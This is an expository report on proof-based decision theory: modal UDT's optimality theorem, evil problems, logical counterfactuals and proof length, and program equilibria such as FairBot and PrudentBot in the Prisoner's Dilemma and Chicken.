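1. Replace the agent in the problem's formulas with a program that always takes action 1, then with one that always takes action 2, and so on. This gives closed formulas that state what each action leads to. Choose n large enough for PA+n to settle all of them.
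2. By extensionality, the agent gets the same outcome from an action as the program that always takes it. PA+n therefore proves, for each action, "if the agent takes this action, it gets the outcome that this action really leads to".
3. The agent searches from the best outcome to the worst, so it stops at the latest when it reaches the best outcome that some action leads to.
4. If it stops earlier, it has a proof that some action leads to an outcome at least as good, and it takes that action. PA+n is sound, so the agent really gets that outcome.

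The number of different □ statements in the problem is always a large enough n, because the table settles by that rank.

Fallenstein first proved the theorem with an axiom tailored to each problem, which stated what every action leads to. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that a weaker assumption is enough. Modal UDT does at least as well as any other modal decision theory if it can prove which action that theory takes in the problem and what outcome that theory gets. Modal UDT could get the same outcome by taking the same action, so its search stops at that outcome or a better one.

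Fallenstein and Herreshoff worked out the version with consistency axioms, which appears in a comment on the post. The commenter believed that nobody had published the fact about closed formulas, but according to a later comment, it is in George Boolos's work on provability logic. According to the same comment, the theorem should also hold for a version of modal UDT with a chicken rule.

Although each problem has a sufficient n, no single n is sufficient for all of them. Whatever n the designer chooses, the agent gets 5 instead of 10 in a version of the consistency example where the payoff of action 1 depends on whether PA+(n+1) is consistent.

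Adding all the consistency axioms at once gives a theory that settles every closed formula of GL, so by the argument above, an agent that uses it does best in every provably extensional problem written in GL. But this agent's choice depends on proofs in a theory with infinitely many extra axioms, and no formula of GL expresses provability in that theory. The agent can still fail in problems that refer to its own theory, which can be written in arithmetic but not in GL.

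*PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes an "escalating" version that stays within GL. Each search uses a theory with one more consistency axiom than the last, so later searches can use the consistency of the earlier theories. Since the number of searches depends only on the number of actions and outcomes, this version also has a highest level.

The post's title refers to a related limit on prediction. The following example, worked out for this report, illustrates it. Suppose action 1 yields 10 if PA+199 is inconsistent and 0 otherwise, and action 2 yields 5. If modal UDT uses PA and checks action 1 first, it takes action 1 at ranks 0 to 200 and action 2 from rank 201 on. It therefore takes action 2, but PA+100 cannot prove this.

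### Evil problems

Every decision theory also has an *evil problem*, one designed to make that theory do badly. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a version with two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box is empty if decision theory X permits taking it in this problem, and contains $2,000 otherwise. The agent knows these rules and may take only one box.

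If X takes the opaque box, it gets nothing, while an agent that takes the transparent box gets $1,000. If X takes the transparent box, it gets $1,000, while an agent that takes the opaque box gets $2,000. Choosing at random does not help X, because the opaque box is empty if there is any chance that X takes it. An agent that always takes the transparent box then does at least as well as X.

The fixed-point theorem lets us write this problem in GL for any modal decision theory X, even though the problem refers to what X does in it. The contents of the opaque box depend on X but not on the agent making the choice. The agent's action therefore occurs only outside □, and the problem is provably extensional.

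In the next table, worked out for this report, X is modal UDT using PA. The table also shows what happens if modal UDT faces the same boxes but uses PA+1. Both agents check the opaque box first for each outcome.

| Rank | Agent using PA takes | Payoff | Opaque box | Agent using PA+1 takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | opaque | $0 | empty | opaque | $0 |
| 1 | transparent | $1,000 | full | opaque | $2,000 |
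| 2 | transparent | $1,000 | full | opaque | $2,000 |
| 3 | transparent | $1,000 | full | opaque | $2,000 |

The agent using PA takes the transparent box and leaves $2,000 in the other one. The agent using PA+1 gets the $2,000, because what happens at rank 0 doesn't affect what PA+1 proves. This agrees with the optimality theorem, which guarantees that some level is sufficient for each problem. But modal UDT with PA+1 has its own evil problem, which requires a higher level, and the same is true of every level after that.

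So no modal decision theory does best in every extensional problem, but it is less clear that this counts against any of them. In the table, the agent using PA proves that it would get $0 from the opaque box and $1,000 from the transparent one, so it takes the transparent one. The opaque box would indeed be empty if the agent took it, so this program could not do better by acting differently, although another program in its place could. An agent fails on an evil problem only when compared with other agents, as in the optimality theorem.

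Skalse considers a similar defence, that X may be right to recommend the transparent box because agents following X would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. Skalse objects that another theory, Y, also seems right to recommend the opaque box. What is rational would then depend on which theory the agent follows, even though the boxes and their contents are the same for both agents.

One could also reply that agents following X and Y face different problems, because if they know which theory they follow, they start with different beliefs about what taking each box would yield. Skalse finds this reply plausible, but it would also exclude some versions of Newcomb's problem. In those versions, agents who know their own decision theory can predict their choice and infer what is in the opaque box, so a one-boxer and a two-boxer would also face different problems.

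It is hard to find a principle that excludes the problem as unfair, because the payoff depends only on the action, and one can set up the boxes without knowing which theory the agent follows. *LDT and everything else can be irrational* raises a related difficulty for logical decision theories, a family that includes UDT. According to the post, its proof that no agent is rational in every problem still works if we compare agents only on fair problems, provided that playing a given game against any of those agents counts as a fair problem.

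### When the outcome depends on a proof

The optimality theorem does not extend to problems that are not extensional. Consider one predictor that pays the agent if PA proves that it takes action 1, and another that pays if PA proves that it takes action 2. Each predictor pays a program that always takes the action it rewards, but no modal decision theory gets paid by both. Every □ statement is true at rank 0, so a modal decision theory takes the same action there in both problems. That action is wrong in one of them, so PA cannot prove that the agent takes the right action in that problem.

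This example shows that no modal decision theory can do best in both problems. Fallenstein's *odd counterfactuals* instead show that modal UDT can be mistaken about an action that would have led to a good outcome. In this problem, action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it yields 0. If PA is sound, it never proves this about an agent that takes action 1, so such an agent always gets 10.

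Modal UDT nevertheless takes action 2. In the table, which is worked out here, the agent uses PA and checks action 1 first for each outcome. The third column gives the outcome of action 1 at each rank, whether or not the agent takes it.

| Rank | □(A ≠ 1) | Action 1 pays | First successful check | Action taken | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | 0 | □(A = 1 → U = 10) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | false | 10 | □(A = 2 → U = 10) | 2 | 5 |
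| 2 | false | 10 | □(A = 2 → U = 5) | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | false | 10 | □(A = 2 → U = 5) | 2 | 5 |

The agent takes action 1 only at rank 0. At that rank PA proves everything, including A ≠ 1, so action 1 yields 0. At every higher rank action 1 would yield 10, but the agent does not take it, so "if A = 1, then U = 0" is vacuously true there too. PA proves this conditional because it holds at every rank, so the agent in effect judges action 1 by rank 0, the only rank where it is a bad choice.

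This is not a spurious proof in the earlier sense, because PA does not prove that the agent avoids action 1. PA also proves exactly one payoff for each action, 0 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, so the agent's proofs give no sign that anything is wrong.

Whether a stronger theory helps depends on the search order. If the agent checks action 1 first and uses PA+1, it takes action 1 at every rank and gets 10. If it checks action 2 first, it gets only 5 with PA+n, however large n is. It takes action 2 at ranks 0 to n and action 1 at rank n+1. Since it has taken action 2 at all lower ranks, □(A ≠ 1) is true at rank n+1, and action 1 pays 0 there. From rank n+2 on, the agent takes action 2 again. A problem can also defeat the agent that checks action 1 first if the payoff depends on proofs in PA+n, the theory the agent uses.

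### Judging counterfactuals by proof length

These agents treat every provable conditional about their actions as information about what would happen. One could instead accept only some of these conditionals, based on the length of their proofs. At a decision theory workshop, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if PA proves φ → ψ, and this proof is much shorter than any proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a genuine counterfactual consequence of φ. Participants nicknamed this the "trolljecture" and suspected that it was false, but at first could not find a good counterexample.

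The idea is attractive in the example of the two notes because the correct conditional about the $10 has a short proof from the world's code, while the obvious proof of a spurious one requires working through the agent's whole computation. The conjecture does not define "genuine" or "much shorter", and it gives only a sufficient condition, so it does not classify every conditional.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* applies the conjecture to the world in which the payoff of action 1 depends on the consistency of PA. There, as explained earlier, PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. PA has no proof that the agent would get anything else, because at rank 0 the agent does take action 1 and gets 0. According to the conjecture, the agent would therefore have got 0 if it had taken action 1. By the same reasoning, PA would have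 been inconsistent, although nothing the agent does can affect whether PA is consistent.

The conjecture gives 0 as the definite payoff. A reasoner who relies only on PA does not know that PA is consistent, but that would be a reason to be uncertain about the payoff rather than to conclude that it is 0.

The post traces the mistake to the step in the proof that infers, from the agent's taking action 1, that its proof search succeeded. This step reasons backwards from the action to the search that caused it. The inference is logically valid, but when we ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, we normally leave the causes of the action unchanged.

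The example also works when PA can prove both conditionals, as it can if the agent searches only proofs up to length n. The proof that action 1 pays 0 is still short, and its length grows only in proportion to log n. PA can also prove that action 1 pays 10, through a step-by-step simulation of the agent that shows it takes action 2. This proof must be longer than n, since otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

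*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposes a repair. The repair adds the axioms that PA+n is consistent for some large n and that the agent takes action 1. The resulting theory may be inconsistent, in which case every statement has a proof, but some proofs are much shorter than others. The repair therefore gives each statement a value between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if the statement's proof is much shorter than the proof of its negation.

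In the counterexample, the new axioms and the world's code give a short proof that the agent gets 10. The known proof that it does not get 10 is longer because it has to go through Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So the repaired version gives the intuitive answer here, and according to the post, it should do so for the odd counterfactuals too. However, according to an update at the top of the post, this version also fails because of another counterexample.

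Another defect is that the values do not always add up like probabilities, even when the logical relation between the statements is easy to prove. They also cannot be very close to 0 or 1 if the axioms lead to a contradiction after a few steps, because every statement then has a fairly short proof. The post notes that mathematicians reasoned mostly coherently in naive set theory before they noticed that it quickly leads to a contradiction, and the values cannot account for this.

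*Counterfactual Induction* builds proof length into logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. This yields well-defined answers about impossible situations but requires a generalised kind of probability. But a well-defined answer can still be wrong, and the counterexamples concern whether short proofs lead to the right answers.

### Counterfactuals that do not come from proofs

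In causal models, one can change an action without changing its causes. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes the standard method. Each variable has an equation that determines its value from its causes. To find out what would happen if a variable had a different value, one deletes its equation and puts the new value into the others. In the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion affects both smoking and cancer, using this method to change whether someone smokes does not change whether they have the lesion.

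The counterexample post finds no good equivalent for logic. The closest is to replace the agent with a program that always takes the action in question, as the proof of the optimality theorem does. This works for the odd counterfactuals, because a program that always takes action 1 gets 10. In Skalse's problem, however, we must decide whether to replace only the agent that chooses a box or also the decision theory X that determines what is in the opaque box. That box yields $2,000 if we replace only the agent, but it is empty if we replace X as well. In Newcomb's problem, we must likewise decide whether to replace the predictor's copy of the agent.

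Philosophers call conditionals with impossible premises *counterpossibles*. On the usual account all of them are true, just as PA proves every conditional whose premise it refutes. This seems wrong when we compare two examples from *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026), "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" and "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised". Only the second seems true.

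Huang and Wen divide worlds into those that obey classical logic and those that need not. For each conditional, a function selects the worlds relevant to its premise, and the conditional is true if its conclusion holds in all of them. If the premise is logically possible, the function selects only worlds that obey classical logic, so one can reason normally about, say, gold with a different atomic number. A contradictory premise no longer implies every conclusion.

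For an agent in PA, this would allow "if I take the $10, I get 0" to be false even if PA proves that the agent does not take the $10. In that case, any world in which the agent takes the $10 must violate either an axiom of PA or classical logic, and Huang and Wen's conditions on the selection function do not determine which. The agent's choice would therefore depend on which worlds its designer had it consider.

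*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* considers Troll Bridge, a problem related to the consistency example, and looks for a solution that still gives probability 1 to everything proved and 0 to everything refuted. An easy solution is causal decision theory in a broad sense, with any notion of counterfactuals, physical or logical, that is not just taken directly from proofs. The post's author was sceptical of this argument for a long time.

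People still disagree about whether a suitable notion of logical counterfactuals exists. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, against a critic who argues that logical counterfactuals can never be well defined. It answers other objections but leaves this one to people who know the research better.

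## Why do copies cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma?

Copies cooperate for different reasons, depending on how they choose. An agent that compares payoffs cooperates if it can prove that its copy will make the same move, because two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. Other programs, such as FairBot, ignore payoffs. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Two FairBots can both find such a proof, so they cooperate.

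The argument from similarity predates these agents. In the 1960s, Anatol Rapoport argued that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate even if they play only once. Howard later explained this from the point of view of one player, Row. The other player, Column, is just as rational and in the same situation, so Column will do whatever Row does, as two good students get the same answer to a sum. Row can therefore expect 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality and held that the players only need to know they have similar abilities.

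LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues call Hofstadter's claim controversial in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a shorter version of the paper by Barasz and colleagues. Players that can read each other's code don't have to assume that they will act alike, because they can try to prove it.

### Two comparing agents

In Nisan's Proposition 3, two comparing agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Cooperating is the proof action, C, and defecting is the default action, D. The proposition states that both cooperate if PA+1 is consistent. (Nisan's payoffs are one point lower than the ones used here, which makes no difference.)

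The players are the same formula with different indices, and the index determines whose payoff a player tries to maximise. They search for proofs of different statements, so it isn't obvious that they make the same move. Nisan first proved the proposition with Löb's theorem, Slepnev commented that the theorem should not be needed, and Nisan later posted a proof without it. Let A and B be the two players' moves, and suppose that PA+1 is consistent, so that the chicken rule does not apply.

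1. Suppose A = C. Then line 3 of the agent's definition applies, so there are numbers a > b for which PA proves that the first player gets a by cooperating and b by defecting.
2. A cooperator gets 0 or 2, and a defector gets 1 or 3. If a or b were any other number, PA would prove that the first player does not take the corresponding action, which Lemma 1 rules out. Since a > b, it follows that a = 2 and b = 1.
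3. The first player gets 2 by cooperating only if the second also cooperates, and 1 by defecting only if the second also defects. PA therefore proves A = B.
4. PA then also proves that the second player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Line 3 applies to the second player too, so B = C.
5. So if the first player cooperates, the second does too. The same argument works in the other direction, so A = B.

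PA can carry out this argument, so it proves that A = B if PA+1 is consistent. If PA+1 is inconsistent, Lemma 1 also gives A = B, since both players defect if PA is inconsistent and both cooperate if PA is consistent. PA therefore proves A = B without any assumption. It then proves the payoffs 2 and 1 for each player, so line 3 applies and both cooperate.

Each player thus cooperates only if PA proves that they act alike, and PA does prove this. The chicken rule prevents PA from proving which move either player makes.

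The proof with Löb's theorem is shorter. If PA proves A = B, line 3 applies to both players and they act alike. By Lemma 1, they also act alike whenever the chicken rule applies. All of this is provable in PA, so PA proves □(A = B) → A = B. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A = B.

### Swapping the labels of both players

The comparing agent treats its two actions differently, so Nisan also considers the game with the labels swapped. In this version, defecting is the proof action, C, and cooperating is the default action, D. Proposition 4 states that both players still cooperate if PA+1 is consistent.

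This was only a conjecture when Nisan published the post. A reader suggested exchanging C and D throughout the proof of Proposition 3, but that would show only that defecting provably yields a lower payoff than cooperating. The agent cooperates by default only if there is no proof that defecting yields a higher payoff, so one must show that no such proof exists.

Suppose the first player defects although the chicken rule does not apply. PA must then have proved that defecting pays more. There are three pairs of payoffs for which this could be true:

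| Payoff for defecting | Payoff for cooperating | What PA would have proved about the other player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | It defects in either case |
| 3 | 2 | It cooperates in either case |
| 3 | 0 | It makes the opposite move |

Lemma 1 rules out the first two rows, because PA would have proved what the other player does. In the third row, PA would also prove that the second player gets 3 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so the second player would defect too. If either player defects, then, so does the other. As in Proposition 3, PA can conclude that A = B, and so that defecting pays 1 and cooperating pays 2. It proves no other payoffs, since it would otherwise prove that a player does not take one of the actions. The search for a reason to defect fails, and both players cooperate by default. (The argument requires both players to have their labels swapped.)

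The next table, worked out for this report, gives both players' move at each rank, the line of the definition that applies, and each player's payoff.

| Rank | Cooperating is the proof action | Cooperating is the default action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | defect (line 1), 1 each | cooperate (line 1), 2 each |
| 1 | cooperate (line 2), 2 each | defect (line 2), 1 each |
| 2 | cooperate (line 3), 2 each | cooperate (line 4), 2 each |
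| 3 | cooperate (line 3), 2 each | cooperate (line 4), 2 each |

The players make the same move at every rank, which is why PA proves A = B. The table also shows that Proposition 3 holds under a weaker assumption than Nisan's. If cooperating is the proof action, both players cooperate from rank 1 on, so the consistency of PA is enough. Proposition 4 does need the consistency of PA+1.

Two copies of modal UDT also cooperate. Whichever move they check first, they have made each move once by rank 1. So from rank 2 on, the first conditional they find that PA proves is "if I cooperate, I get 2".

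### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues study programs that choose by proving what the opponent does. As one of the authors, LaVictoire, wrote when announcing the paper, it came out of a workshop in April 2013 and began with ideas from LessWrong about formalising decision theory. Three of its programs are:

- *CooperateBot* always cooperates.
- *DefectBot* always defects.
- *FairBot* cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects.

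FairBot's definition refers to FairBot itself, which the diagonal lemma allows. When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look stable, like the two answers to Slepnev's puzzle, so it isn't obvious which will happen.

Suppose two people write FairBots in different programming languages. Let F₁ be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and F₂ the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". The proof that both are true is as follows:

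1. From the two programs, PA proves □F₂ → F₁ and □F₁ → F₂.
2. A proof of F₁ ∧ F₂ also yields a proof of each half, so PA proves □(F₁ ∧ F₂) → (□F₁ ∧ □F₂).
3. PA therefore proves □(F₁ ∧ F₂) → (F₁ ∧ F₂).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves F₁ ∧ F₂.

Slepnev first proved this result in an unpublished draft from 2012. If both players are the same program, F₁ and F₂ are the same sentence, and Löb's theorem applies directly to □F₁ → F₁. LaVictoire and colleagues call this a tidy logical accident and prefer the version with two programs because it shows that the players need not be identical. *CliqueBot*, their name for Howard and McAfee's program that cooperates only with identical code, would defect in that version. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) report in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that a project by Berns has formalised the agents of Barasz and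 colleagues in the proof assistant Lean, and that they themselves have formalised versions with a limit on proof length.

Each FairBot needs a proof that the other cooperates. Unlike the comparing agents, the FairBots have no chicken rule, so PA can prove that they cooperate with each other. PA cannot prove that a comparing agent cooperates, so FairBot defects against it even if it does cooperate. The proof-based predictor in Newcomb's problem leaves box 2 empty for the same reason.

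FairBot also differs from the comparing agent in that its definition doesn't use payoffs, so two FairBots would cooperate even if mutual defection gave both a higher payoff.

### What "unexploitable" means

An agent is *unexploitable* if no opponent defects against it while it cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such an agent gets at least 1 against every program, including programs designed to trick it.

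FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. If PA is sound, the opponent then does cooperate, so FairBot cannot be exploited. *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026) assumes slightly less than soundness, only that what PA proves about the outputs of the programs in question is true.

FairBot can be exploited if it searches for proofs in a theory that is consistent but unsound. One such theory, T, is PA plus the false axiom □⊥, which says that PA is inconsistent. Suppose FairBot uses T and its opponent cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent. T proves that the opponent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates. But PA is consistent, so the opponent defects and FairBot gets 0.

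Unexploitability is a limited guarantee. DefectBot is also unexploitable, without any assumption about PA, but it never achieves mutual cooperation. FairBot can also miss a higher payoff. Against CooperateBot, it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so it cooperates and gets 2, although it could have got 3 by defecting.

Unexploitability helps make cooperation stable. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could get more by submitting a different program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) argues that two FairBots form such an equilibrium. If PA is sound, any program that FairBot cooperates with also cooperates, so it gets 2. A program that FairBot defects against gets at most 1. So no program can do better against FairBot than another FairBot, which gets 2. But two DefectBots also form a program equilibrium, because no program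 gets more than 1 against DefectBot. The players' incentives alone therefore do not determine which pair they will choose.

### FairBots that use different theories

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different theories. For this, LaVictoire and colleagues require a theory S to which Löb's theorem applies. Both players' theories must prove everything S proves, and S must prove that they do.

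For example, let one FairBot use PA+1 and the other use T. The two theories contradict each other about whether PA is consistent, but both contain PA, so S can be PA. If PA proves that both players cooperate, PA+1 and T prove it too. Each FairBot then finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so it cooperates. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that both cooperate.

The FairBot that uses T cooperates with the other FairBot for a good reason, though different opponents can exploit it. FairBots need only share enough theorems to cooperate with each other, but a FairBot can be exploited unless everything it proves about its opponent's move is true.

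### PrudentBot

*PrudentBot* is designed to defect against CooperateBot without losing FairBot's other advantages. It cooperates if both of these conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

1. PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The first condition makes PrudentBot unexploitable if PA is sound. The second excludes CooperateBot, which cooperates with DefectBot as it does with everyone else.

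The second condition uses PA+1 because FairBot and PrudentBot defect against DefectBot only when a search for proofs fails. PA+1 can prove that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but PA cannot. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would never prove that FairBot or another PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so it would defect against both.

With PA+1, PrudentBot's second condition provably holds when its opponent is FairBot or another PrudentBot. That leaves only the first condition, which is the same as FairBot's, so the proof that two FairBots cooperate also shows that PrudentBot cooperates with both opponents.

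The table gives the results of all these matches, with the first player named first. The formulas in the second column and the theories in the last were worked out here from the definitions, and they agree with the theories LaVictoire and colleagues mention.

| Match | The first player cooperates if and only if | Actual moves | Payoffs | First theory that proves the moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot and CooperateBot | ⊤ | both cooperate | 2, 2 | PA |
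| FairBot and DefectBot | □⊥ | both defect | 1, 1 | PA+1 |
| FairBot and FairBot | ⊤ | both cooperate | 2, 2 | PA |
| PrudentBot and CooperateBot | □□⊥ | only CooperateBot cooperates | 3, 0 | PA+2 |
| PrudentBot and DefectBot | □⊥ | both defect | 1, 1 | PA+1 |
| PrudentBot and FairBot | ⊤ | both cooperate | 2, 2 | PA |
| PrudentBot and PrudentBot | ⊤ | both cooperate | 2, 2 | PA |

PrudentBot can cooperate with more opponents if it uses a stronger theory for the second condition. For example, a FairBot that searches in PA+1 defects against DefectBot, but only PA+2 can prove this. The standard PrudentBot therefore defects against this FairBot, and both get 1. If PrudentBot checks the second condition in PA+2 instead, the two cooperate and both get 2. This version still defects against CooperateBot, and it remains unexploitable because the first condition has not changed.

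Barasz and colleagues prove that an agent can't cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot without checking how its opponent would play against a third program. Suppose an agent's choice depends only on what PA can prove about the opponent's move against it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot finds this proof and cooperates. Since PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with the agent as well, the agent must treat the two opponents the same way and cooperate with CooperateBot too.

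Barasz and colleagues use the example of a cold to answer the objection that there is nothing wrong with cooperating with CooperateBot. Someone with a cold would prefer to stay at home and not infect others. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, with a small chance of an outbreak there, but it does not. On paper this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays the part of CooperateBot, yet nobody would feel obliged to go out and infect their friends in return. Barasz and colleagues add that one might well negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly.

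### Why no program is best

No program does as well as possible against every opponent, because an opponent can defect against that program alone and cooperate with all others. A *modal agent* is a program whose move depends only on what can be proved about its opponent's moves against it and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. All the programs above except CliqueBot are modal agents. Barasz and colleagues describe three obstacles to a better result even among modal agents.

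*TrollBot* cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot, which gets 2. FairBot and PrudentBot defect against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against them, and they get 1. More generally, if two modal agents do not behave identically against all modal agents, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second, and another does the reverse. So neither agent does at least as well as the other in every match.

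*JustBot* cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same test, so the two always make the same move against the same opponent. But the test does not check how the opponent treats JustBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code can therefore defect against JustBot while JustBot cooperates. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because a modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA proves that they always make the same moves. A standard based only on matches between modal agents would therefore rate JustBot as highly as FairBot, although other programs can exploit JustBot.

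*WaitFairBot* comes in versions for each number K. It cooperates if two conditions hold: PA+K is consistent, and PA+K proves that the opponent cooperates with it. In symbols, with W for "WaitFairBot cooperates" and X for "the opponent cooperates", its definition is

W ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X).

The next table, worked out for this report, shows what happens for K = 1 when the opponent is an ordinary FairBot or a FairBot that searches in PA+2.

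| Rank | WaitFairBot | FairBot using PA | WaitFairBot | FairBot using PA+2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | defects | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| 1 | defects | defects | defects | cooperates |
| 2 | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| 3 | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

WaitFairBot defects at ranks 0 and 1 whatever its opponent does. The ordinary FairBot therefore defects from rank 1 on, and WaitFairBot never finds the proof it needs. The FairBot that uses PA+2 ignores the first two ranks, so it and WaitFairBot both cooperate.

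A stronger theory helps only up to a point. Barasz and colleagues state, without a full proof, that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot if K is large enough. The table suggests that this happens because WaitFairBot defects at ranks 0 to K, just like DefectBot, so a modal agent treats the two alike at those ranks. If K is large enough, the agent has already settled on defecting by rank K, and that one defection prevents WaitFairBot from cooperating at any higher rank. CooperateBot, by contrast, gets 2 against every version of WaitFairBot.

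Barasz and colleagues list finding a useful standard of optimality as an open problem. They consider PrudentBot good enough for the modal agents one might expect to meet. These include agents that do not respond to predictions about others, like CooperateBot and DefectBot, and agents that respond sensibly, like FairBot. The researchers don't expect TrollBot or JustBot to arise naturally, but they know of no elegant way to formalize this argument.

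### What the results do not imply

According to Barasz and colleagues, their theorems do not yet show that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The theorems assume that the players exchange source code with perfect reliability, which is unusual even for programs. The players may also need impossibly long computations, perhaps even in versions that limit proof length.

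The theorems do not apply directly to people either, because reading other people is only slightly like reading source code. Governments and companies may be closer to the model, but the authors would not consider that application straightforward. They claim to show that such a decision theory is possible, not that it is practical. Levine likewise calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept.

Access to the opponent's code does not by itself settle whether cooperation is rational. LaVictoire and colleagues note that Binmore let his players exchange their Gödel numbers and still rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

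## What do these agents do in the game of Chicken?

In Chicken, two comparing agents both swerve and get 3 each, as do two copies of modal UDT. Against a driver that always goes straight, each of these agents swerves and gets only 1. A program can avoid ever crashing, or it can refuse ever to swerve against a driver who goes straight, but it can't do both.

### Copies always make the same move

Chicken is symmetric, which means that if the players exchange moves, they also exchange payoffs. Let A be "the first driver swerves" and B "the second driver swerves". If the drivers are copies, they have the same definition with the roles exchanged:

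A ↔ φ(A, B)

B ↔ φ(B, A)

The formula φ refers to moves and payoffs only inside □. One can show by induction on ranks that the drivers always make the same move:

1. At rank 0 every □ statement is true, so both definitions give the same answer.
2. Suppose the drivers make the same move at every rank below n. The □ statements at rank n depend only on those ranks, and exchanging A and B makes no difference there. So φ(A, B) and φ(B, A) have the same truth value at rank n, and the drivers make the same move at that rank too.

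A ↔ B is therefore true at every rank, so PA proves it. The drivers may run different code, as long as PA proves that both programs satisfy the definition. But the argument fails if the drivers differ in anything that affects their choice, such as the theory in which they search for proofs.

Copies can therefore never reach the outcomes in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. With the payoffs used here, they lose nothing on average, because they get 3 each if both swerve, while an equal chance of 4 and 1 averages 2.5. In other games the limitation is serious. Suppose two players get 1 each if their moves differ and 0 if they match. Copies always get 0, while two people who toss coins get 1/2 on average. A cleverer proof search would not help, because the induction covers every definition of this form.

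Players can act differently only if they differ in some way. They could base a convention on the index that distinguishes them in Nisan's formula, for example that player 0 goes straight, but then they would no longer be copies in the sense of the proof.

The designers could also choose their programs at random. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* proves that the players can achieve any joint probability distribution over their moves this way, even if the designers choose independently. One player's program makes its real move at high ranks and uses its moves at low ranks to signal what the others should do. In Chicken, one designer could toss a coin to choose between a program that always swerves and one that always goes straight. If the other designer submitted a program that swerves unless it proves that its opponent swerves, the two drivers would always make opposite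 moves.

This arrangement is unstable, because the first designer would do better to submit the program that always goes straight. The post gives a stable version for a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector gets 10. One player, chosen at random, gets the 10, so each averages 5 instead of the 2 they would get from mutual cooperation. But the designers must choose from infinitely many programs of increasing complexity.

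### Why comparing agents and modal UDT swerve

Since PA proves that two copies make the same move, it also proves that each driver gets 3 by swerving and 0 by going straight. If swerving is the comparing agent's proof action, line 3 of its definition applies and it swerves. If swerving is the default action and PA+1 is consistent, the agent finds no proof that it would get more by going straight, for the same reason as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it swerves by default.

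The table, worked out here from the definitions, shows what both drivers do at each rank. In the last column, modal UDT checks swerving first and going straight second for each of the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0.

| Rank | Comparing agents, swerving is the proof action | Comparing agents, swerving is the default | Modal UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | straight (line 1) | swerve (line 1) | swerve |
| 1 | swerve (line 2) | straight (line 2) | straight |
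| 2 | swerve (line 3) | swerve (line 4) | swerve |
| 3 | swerve (line 3) | swerve (line 4) | swerve |

Modal UDT first checks "if I swerve, I get 4". At rank 0 this check succeeds, so both copies swerve and get 3. It fails at every higher rank. At rank 1, "if I go straight, I get 4" is still vacuously true, so both go straight and crash. From rank 2 on, the first check to succeed is "if I swerve, I get 3", so both swerve. Two copies that check going straight first crash at rank 0 and swerve from rank 1 on.

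In the bare game, the players choose moves without reading each other's code. Mutual swerving is not a *Nash equilibrium* of this game, which is an outcome where neither player could get more by changing only their own move. If both drivers swerve, either could get 4 instead of 3 by going straight. The bare game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In a third, each swerves with probability 1/2, so they crash a quarter of the time and average 2 each, less than the 3 each that the copies get by both swerving.

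Each copy swerves because it has a proof that it would get 0 by going straight. The copies reason that if one goes straight, the other does too, whereas the test for a Nash equilibrium keeps the other driver's move fixed. A causal decision theorist would object to the copies' reasoning on the same grounds as in Newcomb's problem.

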